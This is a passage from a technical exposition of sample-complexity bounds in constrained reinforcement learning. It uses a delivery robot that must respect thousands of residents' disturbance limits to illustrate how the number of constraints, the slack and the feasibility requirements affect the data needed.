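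The proof uses an environment where the next state is uniformly random whatever the learner does, and the learner knows this, so noise is the only difficulty. The problem then splits into SH separate bandits, one for each state and step. A bandit is a choice among actions with unknown average rewards. To come within ε of the optimum over H steps, the learner must find an action within about ε/H of the best in each bandit. For one task, this takes on the order of AH²/ε² observations per bandit. With m tasks and independent noise, noise can lead to a wrong choice in any of them, so the failure probability for each task must be about m times smaller, which introduces a factor of log m. Multiplying by the SH bandits and dividing by the H observations in each episode gives the bound.

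A lemma in the same paper shows the role of chance more simply. In terms of the building, suppose a passing robot wakes a light sleeper half the time and never wakes a heavy sleeper. A light sleeper has a 1 in 8,192 chance of sleeping through 13 passes. Among 10,000 light sleepers, there is a 70% chance that at least one sleeps through all 13, and that person's records would look the same as a heavy sleeper's. To keep the chance of mistaking any light sleeper for a heavy one below 5%, the designer needs 5 passes if there is one resident and 18 if there are 10,000.

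Constraints also require some logarithmic growth in data when each person's cost has its own noise. Suppose a corridor is either acceptable for everyone or slightly too loud for one unknown resident. Even in the first case, the highest of 10,000 noisy averages will look too high by chance. To tell the two cases apart, the designer needs a number of observations proportional to log m.

The rest of the lower bound does not carry over so easily. A learner with m tasks may use a different policy for each, while a CMDP has one policy that must satisfy everyone, so it does not follow that log m must multiply the whole of H²SA/ε². The argument also requires independent noise. If a loud motor wakes a whole corridor on the same trips, the residents' records contain the same chance events, and the learner has fewer separate chances to be misled. Zhang and colleagues also point out that their lower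 bound does not readily transfer to known rewards. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues analyse that case, although they say that extending their method to unknown costs is straightforward.

### Why constraints are harder than separate tasks

For separate tasks, the data requirement can grow with S instead of S². Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that about SAH³/ε² episodes are enough when the number of reward functions is at most polynomial in S, A and H. This matches the requirement for a single known reward function. For the robot at ε = 0.1, SAH³/ε² is 10 million episodes.

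However, this figure holds only when ε is very small. At larger values of ε, the bound has a second term that is larger than the first, though it grows more slowly as ε shrinks. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, give the second term as H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε, which is 10¹⁵ for the robot. Their own algorithm reduces it to H⁴S²A/ε, or 200 million. That is still 20 times the first term, which is the larger of the two only when ε is below 0.005.

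This much data may not be enough to treat 10,000 limits as 10,000 tasks, because Li and colleagues require the reward functions to be independent of the data. Many CMDP algorithms maximise the reward minus a weighted sum of everyone's costs, and they use the data to choose the weights. There are infinitely many possible weighted sums, so accurate results for the m separate costs are not enough.

HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues avoid this problem by making the model accurate for all policies and costs at once, but this adds the extra factor S. Buckley and colleagues remove that factor, but their bound for relaxed feasibility grows in proportion to m. They compare it with a bound for discounted problems that, like the one above, grows with S² and log m. If we ignore constants and the logarithms they leave out, their bound for the robot is lower up to about 45 people, but more than 100 times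 higher with 10,000. They argue that m will be far below S in most applications, because people usually design constraints by hand. That is plausible for an engineer's list of safety rules, but a separate limit for each resident could easily produce more constraints than states. They leave a bound with both advantages to future work.

### Is the number of constraints "not a major concern"?

That is how HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues sum up the logarithmic growth. They have physical systems such as power grids and communication networks in mind, where an operator can often measure all the relevant quantities at once. Their conclusion follows from the theorem, but it depends on several premises that can fail when each constraint protects a person:

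- Every observation must inform the designer about everyone. A log of corridors does this if the designer already knows how each trip affects each resident. Complaints, medical checks and interviews usually concern one person at a time.
- The number of states must stay the same as people are added. Doubling S multiplies the bound by more than four, a much bigger increase than going from one resident to 10,000. If the robot has to keep track of who is asleep, each resident adds to the state.
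- Residents must accept small violations. For a single constraint, Liu and colleagues prove that SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes are enough for strict feasibility, where ζ is the slack. This is H²/ζ² times their figure for relaxed feasibility. With a slack of one disturbance a day the factor is 100, and with a slack of 0.1 it is 10,000. Adding people can reduce the slack and can never increase it.
- Some policy must satisfy all the limits. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues assume this, but it becomes less likely as people with conflicting needs are added. If the best compromise exceeds some limits by less than ε, the optimistic method may return it without revealing that the limits conflict.

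Even if all these premises hold, the guarantee covers only expected costs. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues warn that a system could still spend a small fraction of its time in harmful states, which might be unacceptable in a power grid.

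## How many of the constraints really count

In the robot's building, the 10,000 limits amount to five, one per corridor, because residents of the same corridor share one cost function. Even if their limits differ, a policy that meets the strictest limit on a corridor meets the others on that corridor too. The designer could delete 9,995 rows from the linear program without changing which policies satisfy it.

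Real residents would differ more. One might also hear half the trips through the next corridor, and another might mind the robot only when it carries a load. But each resident's expected cost is still a weighted sum of the entries in the policy's occupancy measure. There are SA = 100 entries to weigh if the costs don't depend on the trip number and 1,000 if they do, so the costs of any number of residents span at most that many dimensions.

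This caps the dimension of the costs but not the number of different constraints, just as a polygon in a plane can have thousands of sides. If thousands of residents have slightly different sensitivities, each resident's limit can rule out a few policies that no other limit does.

Usually, far fewer limits matter at the best policy. In the earlier example where the first corridor earns the most, the best policy puts only that corridor's residents exactly at their limit, and one row covers them all. A constraint that the solution meets exactly is called binding. This building therefore has five effective constraints if we count different cost functions, and one if we count different binding constraints. Some known bounds depend on quantities like these instead of the full m.

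### Exploring before anyone has named a cost

Reward-free exploration has two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent gathers data without seeing any reward or cost. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and must find a nearly optimal policy without collecting more data. Data that suffice for every possible reward function also suffice for every resident's cost.

A common method gives the agent an artificial bonus for uncertainty. After the agent has tried an action in a given state n times, the bonus for that state-action pair is roughly proportional to 1/√n. Before each episode, the agent plans to collect as much bonus as it can, which leads it to the pairs it has the least data on. Eventually even the best plan collects little bonus, which means that no policy visits poorly explored parts of the environment often enough for its predicted costs to be badly wrong.

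Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, use a method of this kind, and their proof shows how the number of costs affects the bound. The agent predicts an action's future value by averaging over the values of the possible next states. For one fixed list of these values, n observations give an error of about H/√n, regardless of the number of states S. But the list depends on the weight on each cost, and there are infinitely many possible weights.

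Wu and colleagues handle this with a finite grid of lists, fine enough that every possible list is close to a grid point. They apply the union bound to the grid, which has at most (3H/ε)^S points. The logarithm of that number is S·log(3H/ε), so the agent needs about S times as much data as it would for a single list.

If the agent will only face weighted sums of m known costs, the grid can cover the weights instead of the future values, and it then has (3H/ε)^m points. The proof can use whichever grid is smaller, so the extra factor is min{m, S}. With H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the logarithm of the number of grid points is about 29 for the five corridor costs. For 10,000 separate costs, it is 57,000 with the grid of weights but only 114 with the grid of future values, because that grid depends on the robot's 20 states and not on the number of people.

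### When the weights keep changing

Wu and colleagues study an agent whose goals change, such as a self-driving car whose passengers differ in how much they care about a steady ride or fast acceleration. In the robot's building, the equivalent would be a manager who announces each morning how much weight the robot must give to each resident's disturbance that day. The manager may deliberately choose the weights for which the robot is least prepared. The robot's regret compares each day's result with the best policy for that day's weights.

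Wu and colleagues prove that an algorithm can keep regret to about √(min{m, S}·H²SAK), and that no algorithm can improve on this in general, except by logarithmic factors. For the robot, going from one objective to 20 multiplies this bound by √20, or about 4.5, and adding more objectives after that doesn't increase it.

A robot that explores first and learns the weights afterwards needs at most about min{m, S}·H³SA/ε² episodes. With ε = 0.1, this upper bound is 10 million episodes for one objective, 50 million for five and 200 million for 20 or more. The lower bound is smaller by a factor of H but also contains min{m, S}.

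The lower bound comes from an environment shaped like a tree. The agent moves down to one of many leaves and takes an action, which sends it to one of m final states with almost equal probabilities. If the weights can later favour any combination of final states, the agent must learn the small differences between these probabilities for every action. It must do this at every leaf because the weights can also reward it for going to a particular leaf. When there are fewer objectives than leaves, the proof uses the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a geometric result, to single out each leaf. This requires m to be at least a large multiple of the logarithm of the number of leaves.

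The argument does not show that m constraints are hard, because an agent that needs only one policy for one fixed reward could settle on a good leaf and ignore the rest. Wu and colleagues call it a fundamental difference that a CMDP has a single known objective, while their agent must be ready for any weighting. Many CMDP algorithms also work with changing weights, but they choose those weights themselves and need only enough accuracy to find one policy.

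The paper's simulation happens to have the same dimensions as the robot's building, with 20 states, five actions and ten steps. Over 5,000 episodes, regret rose as the number of objectives increased from 1 to 30. The simulation used random weights because the most damaging ones are too hard to compute, so it illustrates the upper bound better than the lower one.

Wu and colleagues also correct Zhang, Ma and Singla's upper bound for m separate tasks, described earlier as log(m)·H⁵SA/ε². One step in its proof treats policies as independent of data that influenced them. The repair Wu and colleagues suggest adds a factor of S to the bound. However, their own algorithm needs only about log(m)·H⁴SA/ε² episodes for the same problem, so the number of episodes needed still grows logarithmically with m.

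### One policy that meets every limit

We can picture a policy's expected costs as a point with m coordinates, one per person. The limits define a target region, and the agent tries to bring its average costs into that region. Theorists call this approachability, after a 1956 theorem by David Blackwell about repeated games.

Yu, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL*, give a simple algorithm for this. After each day, the robot works out every resident's average disturbance so far. It gives each resident a weight proportional to the amount by which that average exceeds the limit, and no weight if the average is within it. It then plans the next day to reduce the weighted sum, with a bonus for exploration. Yu and colleagues prove that after K days, the distance from the average to the target region is at most about

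√(min{m, S} · m · H³SA / K).

A version with a second set of weights also maximises reward. It requires that the set of achievable results not merely touch the target region at a tangent, a geometric condition that plays the role of slack.

The bound contains an extra m because the distance is Euclidean. Each person's cost per step lies between 0 and 1, so a vector of m costs can have a Euclidean length of up to √m. To bring the distance below 0.1 for 10,000 residents, the robot would need 200,000 times as many days as the single-constraint formula gives. Even then, the guarantee concerns averages over all days, so quiet days can offset noisy ones.

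Yu and colleagues also give a lower bound on the distance that grows as √m. They take a hard problem with one constraint and copy the constraint m times. The worst person's excess is no larger with 10,000 copies than with one, so the growth comes entirely from measuring the distance instead of the worst person's excess.

When m is at most S, the upper bound grows in proportion to m and the lower bound only as √m. Yu and colleagues do not close this gap. They explain that estimating a probability distribution does not become harder with more outcomes when error is measured by Euclidean distance, so the usual proof techniques give no stronger lower bound.

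Miryoosefi and Jin (2021), in *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, separate the work of learning the environment from the work of meeting the limits. In the robot's building, their method would go as follows:

1. Explore without regard to costs, until the data are good enough for any weighted sum of residents' costs.
2. Choose any starting weights.
3. Use the data to find a policy with nearly the lowest weighted cost.
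4. Run that policy for one day and record every resident's total.
5. Raise the weights of residents whose totals were above the limit and lower those of residents below it. If the Euclidean length of the list of weights exceeds 1, scale it back to 1.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 about H²·log(m/δ)/ε² times. The final policy picks one of the resulting policies at random.

This finds a policy that meets the limits, without taking the reward into account. To maximise reward as well, the designer also requires the reward to reach some target, and searches for the highest target that a policy can meet. The search multiplies the data needed by only a logarithmic factor.

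Exploration requires about min{m, S}·H⁴SA/ε² episodes, which is 2 billion for the robot with ε = 0.1 and at least 20 constraints. The repetitions of step 4 take about 120,000 days with 10,000 residents, if we ignore constants. So once the robot has explored the building, learning to satisfy thousands of constraints takes very little extra data.

Residents may object to this method because, during exploration, the robot goes wherever its estimates are most uncertain, regardless of the residents' limits. Miryoosefi and Jin acknowledge that, for this reason, they can't guarantee low regret. The method suits a simulator, or a building before the residents move in.

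The factor min{m, S} also leaves out some of the growth in m. Miryoosefi and Jin assume that the list of everyone's costs at each step has a Euclidean length of at most 1. If 2,000 residents live on each corridor, a trip disturbs 2,000 people, so the list has length √2,000, or about 45. Dividing all costs by 45 meets the assumption, but the allowed error must then shrink by the same factor, which multiplies the data needed by 2,000. Multiplying this by min{m, S} = 20 gives a total factor of 40,000.

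If the designer first replaces each corridor's residents with a single constraint, the list has length 1 and the factor falls to 5, though the building and everyone's protection are unchanged. The bound therefore does not measure how hard the problem is, since removing duplicate constraints can reduce it by a factor of 8,000.

### Polynomial growth is not always necessary

HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues' bound grows with S² and log m and does not use the Euclidean distance. So if the costs are known, an extra factor of about S·log m is enough for relaxed feasibility, even with 10,000 different cost functions. The factors of m and 2,000 above come from the method of proof.

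A similar argument should apply to strict feasibility. Buckley and colleagues prove a bound for strict feasibility that grows as m³, which is a trillion when m = 10,000. The bound for an earlier method grows only as m but depends more heavily on the length of the task. If a designer has a model that predicts every resident's cost under every policy to within about εζ/H, where ζ is the slack, the designer can tighten all the limits by that amount and lose reward of order ε. Learning such a model takes about S·log m times as much data as Liu and colleagues need for one constraint with the same slack, and for large m this factor is far below m³.

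These arguments hold only when the costs are known. If the designer must also estimate each person's cost from noisy observations, the logarithmic growth described earlier applies to those observations too.

### Limits force a policy to spread out

Constraints can also increase the need for data by changing the best policy. As explained earlier, a linear program has an optimal solution with no more positive unknowns than rows. In the discounted model, where the same rules apply at every step, the program has S flow rows and m rows for people. Some optimal policy therefore uses at most S + m combinations of state and action, and no policy can use more than SA.

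If we treat the robot's building as a problem of this kind, the maximum rises from 21 combinations with one constraint to 100 with 80 constraints, and does not rise further with more constraints. The earlier maximum was 800 because the policy could also vary with the trip number.

A learner with a simulator gains little from a policy that uses few combinations, because in the worst case it has to try all 100 to find the good ones. An offline learner can gain more. If its data come from a skilled operator who usually made good choices, it may need reliable evidence about only one action per state. Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, show that constraints can take away this advantage. They prove that in the worst case an offline learner needs on the order of

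min{SA, S + m} · C / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples to come within ε of the best reward while keeping violations very small. Without constraints, the corresponding bound has S in place of the minimum. C is the best policy's coverage ratio, the largest of the ratios that Ko and colleagues use. Chen and colleagues add a limit on the sum of these ratios over all combinations.

The hard environment consists of many copies of one choice. In each copy, the agent can take a neutral action that earns nothing, or an action from one of several pairs. Each pair contains an uncertain action and a companion. The uncertain action either gains or loses one small unit, and the agent does not know which. The companion always loses half a unit. The constraints require the agent to use the uncertain action no more often than its companion, and cap how often it may use the companion.

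A pair with a good uncertain action still yields a net gain of half a unit, so it is worth using as often as the cap permits. Without the constraints, the agent would need to find only one good action in each copy and could use it all the time, but with them it must find every good pair. Likewise, if every corridor in the building has a tight limit, the robot can't rely on one good corridor and must learn which others are worth using. The constraints are the same in every version of the hard environment, so the difficulty is in learning what the actions earn, and it remains even if everyone's costs are known.

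The theorem assumes at least eight constraints, at least three actions, a discount factor of at least ½ and a coverage ratio of at least 2. Its parameter S must be at least 4, and the hard environment may have up to 4S + 1 states.

Under the theorem, either the expected loss of reward is large or the expected violation, summed over all constraints, is at least some constant. An algorithm allowed to exceed each of 80 limits by 0.1 can have a total violation of 8, which may be above that constant. The theorem therefore does not settle how much data relaxed feasibility needs when there are many people. It applies most clearly when designers want almost no violation.

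Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that satisfies every limit with high probability. Ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor of 1/φ², where φ measures the slack, it needs about 1/(1 − γ) times as much data as the lower bound. The algorithm adjusts an occupancy measure and the constraints' Lagrange multipliers together, one record at a time. It excludes occupancy measures that put too much weight on state-action pairs that are rare in the data. It requires the slack and an upper bound on C as inputs, although a variant can start with a low guess for C and double it until the reward stops improving.

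For the robot, adding people multiplies the minimum in these bounds by less than five. But limits can also raise the coverage ratio, C. Suppose the operator sent 92% of last year's trips down the first corridor and 2% down each of the others. Without limits, the best policy always uses the first corridor, so C is about 1.1. If only the first corridor is limited, to three trips in ten, the best policy can send 17.5% of trips down each of the others, which raises C about eightfold, to 17.5/2 = 8.75.

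| Lower bound | What the learner must do | How m enters | Does it concern constraints? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Prepare for any weighting of m objectives | min{m, S} in data, its square root in regret | No, only changing preferences |
| Yu and colleagues | Bring average costs close to a target region | √m in Euclidean distance | Yes, but the growth comes from adding up identical violations |
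| Chen and colleagues | Find one policy from fixed data with very little total violation | min{SA, S + m} in data | Yes |

### Counting only the limits that bind

The bounds above hold for the worst environment of a given size, where halving the error takes four times as much data. Jiang and Ye (2024) prove in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* that in any one environment that meets their conditions, halving the error eventually takes only about twice as much data.

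They start from the same property of linear programs as Chen and colleagues, but count only binding constraints. Some optimal solution has S + m′ positive unknowns, where m′ is the number of binding constraints that remain after removing redundant ones. Their values are the only solution to a system of S + m′ linear equations. In the example where only the first corridor in the robot's building is at its limit, m′ = 1. If we again treat the building as a discounted problem, there are 21 equations to solve, whether the robot has ten neighbours or 10,000.

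The learner does not know in advance which limits bind, so it uses samples from a simulator to find out. It removes one state-action pair at a time from the estimated linear program and leaves the pair out if the best achievable reward hardly changes. It then tests each person's limit in a similar way. Once it has found the right equations, it keeps solving them as new data arrive. After each round, it adjusts their right-hand sides to account for how much of each person's total allowance the earlier solutions have used.

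This only works if the learner can distinguish a real change in reward from an estimation error. Jiang and Ye define the gap as the smallest non-zero change that such removals can cause, and the estimation error must be less than half of it. Near-duplicate constraints can make the gap very small, while exact duplicates don't affect it because removing one changes nothing. Suppose two residents of the first corridor have limits of 3 and 3.001. Without the stricter limit, the robot could earn only 0.0005 more a day, so the estimation error must be below 0.00025. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations of each state-action pair, so n must be on the order of 16 million, before other factors. Near-duplicates are likely among thousands of slightly different people, and the learner has to tell them apart even though the difference doesn't matter to a designer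 who accepts an error of 0.1.

Jiang and Ye also assume that every state has an action that imposes no burden on anyone. The robot has no such action unless the designer allows it to skip trips. Their full bound still grows polynomially with the number of constraints, m, and also depends on how strongly small errors in the equations affect the solution.

Even without constraints, the new bound is lower than those of the best worst-case methods only when the error ε is very small. The new bound is about S⁴A/((1 − γ)⁴Δε), where Δ measures the gap, compared with SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) for the worst-case methods. With 20 states and 1/(1 − γ) = 10, the new bound is lower only when ε is below about Δ/80,000, ignoring logarithms. For a robot that may be off by a tenth of a disturbance a day, the worst-case bounds are more useful.

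## The margin left when everyone must be satisfied at once

Protecting more people can also indirectly increase the data needed, through the factor 1/ζ² in the bounds for strict feasibility. This factor does not contain m, but the slack ζ depends on whose limits the policy has to respect.

Under a given policy, each person's margin is their limit minus their expected cost. The slack is the largest margin that one policy can give everyone at once. With b_i for person i's limit and C_i(π) for their expected total cost under policy π, Zuo and Stradi define it for m constraints as

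ζ = max over policies π of min over people i of (b_i − C_i(π)).

In the robot's building, everyone's limit is 3 disturbances a day. The robot can give any one resident a margin of 3 by staying out of their corridor, but it can't stay out of all five corridors. If it uses each corridor twice a day, everyone has a margin of 1. The policy that gives everyone the largest margin at once may earn little reward, but it shows how far the robot can stay below everyone's limit when its estimates are uncertain. If that margin is zero, some policy satisfies everyone, but every such policy leaves at least one person exactly at their limit. If it is negative, no policy satisfies everyone.

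### The worst weighted average

Slack has a second form, which makes it easier to see what adding a person does:

1. Take any policy and list everyone's margin. A weighted average of the list, with non-negative weights that sum to one, is never below the smallest margin, and it equals the smallest margin when all the weight is on that person. So the minimum over people is also the minimum over all possible weightings.
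2. Describe the policy by its occupancy measure. For fixed weights, the weighted average margin is linear in the occupancy measure, and for a fixed occupancy measure it is linear in the weights. The weightings and the occupancy measures both form closed, bounded and convex sets.
3. Under these conditions, John von Neumann's minimax theorem allows the maximum and the minimum to change places.

The result, with w_i for the weight on person i, is

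ζ = min over weightings w of max over policies π of Σ w_i · (b_i − C_i(π)).

We can picture this as a game in which a critic chooses the weights and the robot replies with the policy that maximizes the weighted average margin. The slack is the weighted average margin the robot achieves against the most damaging weights.

When a new person gets a limit, the critic can still use every old weighting by giving that person no weight, and can also use new ones. The slack can therefore fall but not rise. It stays the same if a policy with the most slack already gives the new person at least that margin.

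The two forms also make slack easy to check by hand. The smallest margin under any one policy is a lower bound on the slack, and the largest average margin that any policy can achieve under a given weighting is an upper bound. If the two bounds are equal, they equal the slack. A planner who knows all the probabilities can find the slack with a linear program that adds an unknown z and maximises it while keeping each person's expected cost plus z within their limit.

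### When more people reduce the slack

Suppose one of the robot's five corridors has no residents. The robot can make all ten trips there and disturb nobody, so the slack is 3. Thousands of people could move into the other four corridors without changing this. When the first resident moves into the empty corridor, the slack falls to 1. Spreading the trips evenly gives everyone a margin of 1. No policy does better, because if we take one resident from each corridor, those five people share ten disturbances whatever the robot does, and their equally weighted average margin is always 3 − 2 = 1. Thousands more people with the same limit can then move in without reducing the slack. It would fall only if they also ordered more deliveries, reaching zero at 15 trips a day.

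When people compete for something scarce, the slack shrinks as their number grows. Suppose an automated service makes 100 home visits a day among m people, and each has a right to an average of 0.05 visits a day, or one every 20 days. A person's margin is their expected number of daily visits minus 0.05. If the service shares its visits equally, everyone's margin is 100/m − 0.05. The total is always 100 visits, so the average margin is the same under every policy, and no policy can give everyone a larger one. The slack is therefore 0.95 for 100 people, 0.05 for 1,000 and zero for 2,000. With more than 2,000 people, the service can't give everyone the visits they have a right to. The number of actions also grows with m, since the service chooses whom to visit.

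People's needs also differ. Suppose the residents are spread evenly across the robot's five corridors, and their limits are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.2. (Differences in a fixed background cost would have the same effect, because only the gap between limit and cost matters.) Only the strictest limit on each corridor counts. The robot can adjust its trips to give the five people with these limits equal margins, so the slack is 2 less than the average of their limits. The slack averages 1 with one resident per corridor, about 0.63 with 100 residents in total, and about 0.31 with 10,000.

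How far the slack falls depends on the most demanding people. If limits vary only between 2.5 and 3.5, the slack never drops below 0.5. But if one person in a thousand has a limit of 0.1, perhaps because of an illness, the slack can't exceed 0.1 in a building where such a person lives. The chance that a building has at least one such resident is about 10% with 100 residents and almost 100% with 10,000.

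A resident whose limit is zero reduces the slack to zero, even if the robot can easily avoid their corridor. A designer who knows which actions disturb that person can fix this by deleting those actions instead of imposing a limit. The robot then makes 2.5 trips a day along each of the other four corridors, and the remaining residents have a slack of 0.5. Deleting actions doesn't work if every action carries a small risk of disturbing the person.

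So slack falls when people compete for something scarce, or when a larger group happens to include someone with an unusually strict limit, not merely because there are many people. The most damaging weights in the minimax form help distinguish these two causes. In the visits example everyone has equal weight, while in the example of the resident with a limit of 0.1, all the weight is on that resident.

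### Why exact limits take more data

Vaswani and colleagues show how the slack ζ affects the number of samples needed, up to logarithmic factors, when there is one constraint and a simulator. Relaxed feasibility takes about SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, no more than the same problem without a constraint. Strict feasibility takes about SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²), and no algorithm can do better in general. Strict feasibility therefore needs about 1/((1 − γ)ζ)² times as many samples, which is 100 times as many if 1/(1 − γ) is 10 and the slack is 1.

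The algorithm is the same in both versions except for its settings. It estimates the transition probabilities, shifts the constraint's limit slightly, and then adjusts a Lagrange multiplier on the constraint, like the methods described earlier. Because the resulting policies depend on the data, it controls their statistical error by adding tiny random amounts to the rewards, so that each multiplier leads to a single best policy, and by rounding the multipliers to a finite grid.

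The difference in data comes from the direction in which the algorithm shifts the limit. Suppose a designer makes everyone's limit stricter by Δ to allow for errors in the estimates. One way to meet the stricter limits is to use the policy with the most slack on a share Δ/ζ of days and the best policy on the others. Person i's expected cost is then at most

(1 − Δ/ζ) · b_i + (Δ/ζ) · (b_i − ζ) = b_i − Δ.

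The lost reward is at most H · Δ/ζ, because no day earns more than H. This argument covers any number of people, since the policy with the most slack gives all of them a margin of at least ζ at the same time. (For a similar reason, slack also caps the prices that learning methods need.)

To keep the loss below ε, the designer can tighten the limits by about εζ/H, so the estimated costs must be accurate to within εζ/H instead of ε. Errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so this takes H²/ζ² times as much data. In the discounted model, 1/(1 − γ) replaces H and the factor becomes 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²), which is the ratio between Vaswani and colleagues' two bounds.

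They use an example with two choices to show why a cleverer algorithm can't avoid this. In a version with numbers, a busy policy earns 10 a day and exceeds the limit by 1, while a quiet policy earns nothing and stays 1 below it. The slack is 1, and the best plan is to toss a fair coin between them, which earns 5 a day on average. Suppose the data wrongly suggest that the quiet policy stays only 0.9 below the limit. A designer who must not exceed the limit will then choose the quiet policy with probability 1/1.9, or about 0.53, and earn about 0.26 a day less than the best plan.

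Now suppose the busy policy exceeds the limit by only 0.1 and the quiet one stays only 0.1 below it. The slack is 0.1, and the same error of 0.1 makes the quiet policy appear to have no margin at all. The designer can never use the busy policy and loses all 5. Under relaxed feasibility with ε = 0.1, the designer could still use the coin toss despite the error, because it would appear to exceed the limit by only 0.05.

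The formal lower bound uses a larger environment with the same difficulty, where the agent can travel to any of about S places, each with A actions. The possible versions of this environment differ only in how likely one of these actions is to keep the agent where it is. An algorithm must test all SA actions at the higher precision to identify the version. The theorem has one constraint, but copying that constraint m times changes neither the problem nor the slack, so the bound also holds for m people.

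A designer does not need to know the slack in advance. Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate it to within a factor of two with about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) extra samples, far fewer than strict feasibility already requires. For many constraints, Buckley and colleagues' bound contains the same 1/ζ² and a factor of m³ that comes from setting a Lagrange multiplier for each person.

Slack affects the number of samples in the same way when there are too many states to list. Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, describe each state-action pair by d known features and assume that the transition probabilities, reward and cost are linear in these features. Relaxed feasibility then takes about d²/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples, and strict feasibility takes about d²/((1 − γ)⁶ε²ζ²). They conjecture that no algorithm can improve the dependence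 on ζ. Their theorem covers one constraint. With many people, each person's cost would have to be linear in the features, so 10,000 linearly independent costs would require at least 10,000 features.

### How quickly the need for data can grow

In the visits example, going from 100 people to 1,000 reduces the slack from 0.95 to 0.05, which multiplies 1/ζ² by 361. The service also has ten times as many actions, so the bound for strict feasibility grows by a factor of about 3,600, far more than the logarithmic growth described earlier.

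Relaxed feasibility removes the slack from the bound, but it doesn't solve the service's problem. An allowance of ε = 0.1 seems small for ten daily disturbances, but it exceeds the 0.05 visits a day each person is entitled to, so the service could meet its obligations without ever visiting some people. To promise everyone at least 0.045 visits a day, it must set ε = 0.005 for the limits, which takes 400 times as much data.

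A real environment may be easier than these worst-case bounds suggest, because rare events have low variance, which makes their averages easier to estimate. When the number of people rises from 100 to 1,000, each person's chance of receiving a randomly assigned visit falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the variance of their daily total falls from about 1 to 0.1.

A rough calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose the service assigns every visit at random and the designer estimates each person's expected daily visits from the records. The designer needs 95% confidence that every estimate is within a tenth of the slack. Bernstein's inequality, which Vaswani and colleagues also use, accounts for the variance. After n days, its main error term is √(2 · variance · log(4m/δ)/n), and a second term shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Solving for n gives the last column of this table.

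| People, m | Slack | 1/ζ² compared with m = 100 | Days of records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 1 | 2,100 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 361 | 93,000 |
| 1,900 | 0.0026 | 130,000 | 18 million |

From 100 people to 1,000, the number of days grows by a factor of 44. If the variance had not fallen, it would have grown by a factor of about 430. Rare visits help a great deal at first, but they can't compensate once the promises nearly conflict. From 1,000 people to 1,900, the variance falls by less than half, while 1/ζ² grows by another factor of 361.

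This calculation applies to one fixed policy, but a learning algorithm must compare many. Vaswani and colleagues' lower bound also rules out such a reduction in general, because costs are not rare in the hard environments they use.

### Slack in long-run averages

Discounting gives less weight to harm in the distant future. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, Wei, Li and Yang (2025) instead study an agent that runs forever and must keep its long-run average cost per step within a limit. With a simulator and one constraint, relaxed feasibility takes about SA/ε² samples, multiplied by a measure of how slowly the environment settles into its long-run behaviour. Strict feasibility takes 1/ζ² times as many.

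The slack is now a margin per step. For the robot, a slack of one disturbance a day is ζ = 0.1 per trip, so 1/ζ² is 100, the same factor as in the discounted model. Wei and colleagues prove that this factor is unavoidable. The part of their lower bound that concerns the time an environment spends in states it will eventually leave for good applies only to algorithms that sample every state-action pair equally often. Their upper bound assumes the designer knows a positive lower bound on the slack and limits on how slowly the environment settles. It also requires a condition on the variance of future rewards and costs.

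The guarantee does not protect residents once the draw is made. The final policy picks one deterministic policy at random at the start and follows it forever, like the building's manager who draws once and keeps the result. An unlucky resident could therefore be over the limit permanently.

### Exact limits after learning online

Liu and colleagues' online bound for strict feasibility is about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes for one constraint, so it depends on the slack ζ in the same way. Vaswani and colleagues' lower bound also applies to the online setting, since anyone with a simulator can use it to run an online algorithm.

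The final policy is a random choice among all the policies the robot used while learning, including early ones that may have broken the limit. To bring their average within the limit, the robot plans throughout with a limit stricter by Δ = εζ/(2H), so each day offsets a little of the excess caused by estimation errors. With ε = 0.1 and a slack of 1, Δ is 0.005 disturbances a day.

This also explains how slack enters the bound. After K days, estimation errors can cause a total excess of about √(SAH³K), while the stricter limit reduces the total by K · Δ. The reduction matches the excess after about SAH³/Δ² days. For the robot, this takes 4 billion days, during which the stricter limit offsets up to 20 million disturbances. With a slack of 0.1, it takes 400 billion days.

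These totals are worst cases rather than forecasts, but they show what the method gives up by applying the limit only to the final mixture of policies. Earlier policies can exceed the limit, so early residents bear the excess and later residents receive the compensation. The algorithm also needs the slack as an input.

### Keeping every limit from the first day

A designer who already has a safe policy can avoid such violations. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows how to do this for one constraint without knowing the transition probabilities. At first the robot uses only the safe policy. Once it has enough data that even a pessimistic estimate of this policy's cost is comfortably within the limit, it considers others. Each day it then uses the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those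 whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit. With high probability, every day's policy satisfies the limit in expectation. Regret grows as √K divided by the safe policy's margin.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues also give a method for designers who know that a policy with a certain margin exists, but not which one. The method keeps signed violation below a constant that does not grow with K. The constant contains H⁴S³A divided by the square of the margin, which for the robot is 400 million even with a margin of 1.

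When there are many people, a known safe policy may have a much smaller margin than the best available one. An old delivery schedule might keep within everyone's limit but leave one resident almost no margin, and the learner can rely only on the smallest margin. Call this known margin ζ₀. Zuo and Stradi, whose method of mixing safe and uncertain policies appeared earlier, give an algorithm that improves on such a start:

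1. Estimate the slack optimistically, and find a candidate policy that might achieve it.
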